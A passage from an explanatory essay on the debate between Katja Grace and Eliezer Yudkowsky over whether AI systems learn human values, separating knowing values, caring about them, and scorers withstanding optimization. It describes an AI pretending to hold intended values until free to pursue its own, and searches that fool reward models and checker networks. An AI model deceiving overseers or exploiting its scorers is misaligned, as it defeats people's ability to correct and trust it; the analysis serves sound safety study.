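or how much worse, by your own standard, the AI's favourite outcome is than yours. Suppose U and V agree exactly on a million ordinary outcomes, of which the best scores 1, and differ only over one strange outcome, which V scores 5 and U scores 0. A test on the ordinary outcomes finds no difference at all, yet D is 1, which is everything there was to gain. So values that are very close on average can be very far apart once someone maximizes them. More data of the ordinary kind would not reduce D.

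The definition also partly supports Grace. Both debaters expected D to be large even between two people, so a large D alone doesn't show that an AI would be worse than human rule. The AI's favourite outcome would also have to be worse than what other people would choose, and people at least tend to choose futures with people in them.

### Knowing, caring and withstanding search

Much of the disagreement over Grace's essay arose because people used the phrase "learn human values" to mean different things. It can mean that an AI can represent what people value, as it represents facts about chemistry, that those values motivate the AI to act, or that the component that scores outcomes stays accurate when something searches for the outcomes it scores highest. An AI could meet any one of these definitions without meeting the others.

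Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never doubted an AI would understand human values, and that he and others had said for a decade that it would know them and not care. His critics pointed to *Magical Categories*, which describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories like "good". They took this to mean that he expected learning to fail, at least in the early systems whose values developers would have to set before the AI became too powerful to change. Yudkowsky does write there that no training data could fully mark out those boundaries, which supports the critics on that point. But the text is about whether labels convey the concept, so it is compatible with a far more capable AI working the concept out later.

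The evidence is much stronger for some of the three meanings than for others. Current models represent a great deal about what people like and how they talk about right and wrong. This has weakened the old fear of leaving one value out, which *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares with the worry that English is too fragile to learn. Language models put adjectives in the usual English order although no programmer told them to. Fooling images provide no evidence about whether an AI is moved by values, because a classifier isn't trying to achieve anything. Grace says the main danger is an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to pursue its own. She concedes that its real values could then be almost anything.

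Fooling images bear on the third meaning, where the evidence is least reassuring. The 2026 search found gibberish that a reward model scored far above GPT-5's answers. That reward model ranked first on a leading test, so the weakness is not limited to older networks such as AlexNet.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares mainly emphasize the second meaning. They argue that training an AI to behave well does not determine what it ends up wanting. This argument would hold even if a scorer had no errors for a search to find. More hopeful reviewers called the book overconfident. A person can share their optimism about motives and still expect today's scorers to fail under a strong search.

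An AI's knowledge could make up for a weak scorer if the AI used it. A language model, if asked, will answer that people would not like a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces, so a system could pass every high-scoring plan to such a model and discard those it rejects. This is the same defence as Nguyen's, which requires several networks to agree. It should stop a search that uses only the original score. If the search also has access to the second model's verdict, the verdict becomes another learned score to maximize, as happened when evolution fooled three networks at once.
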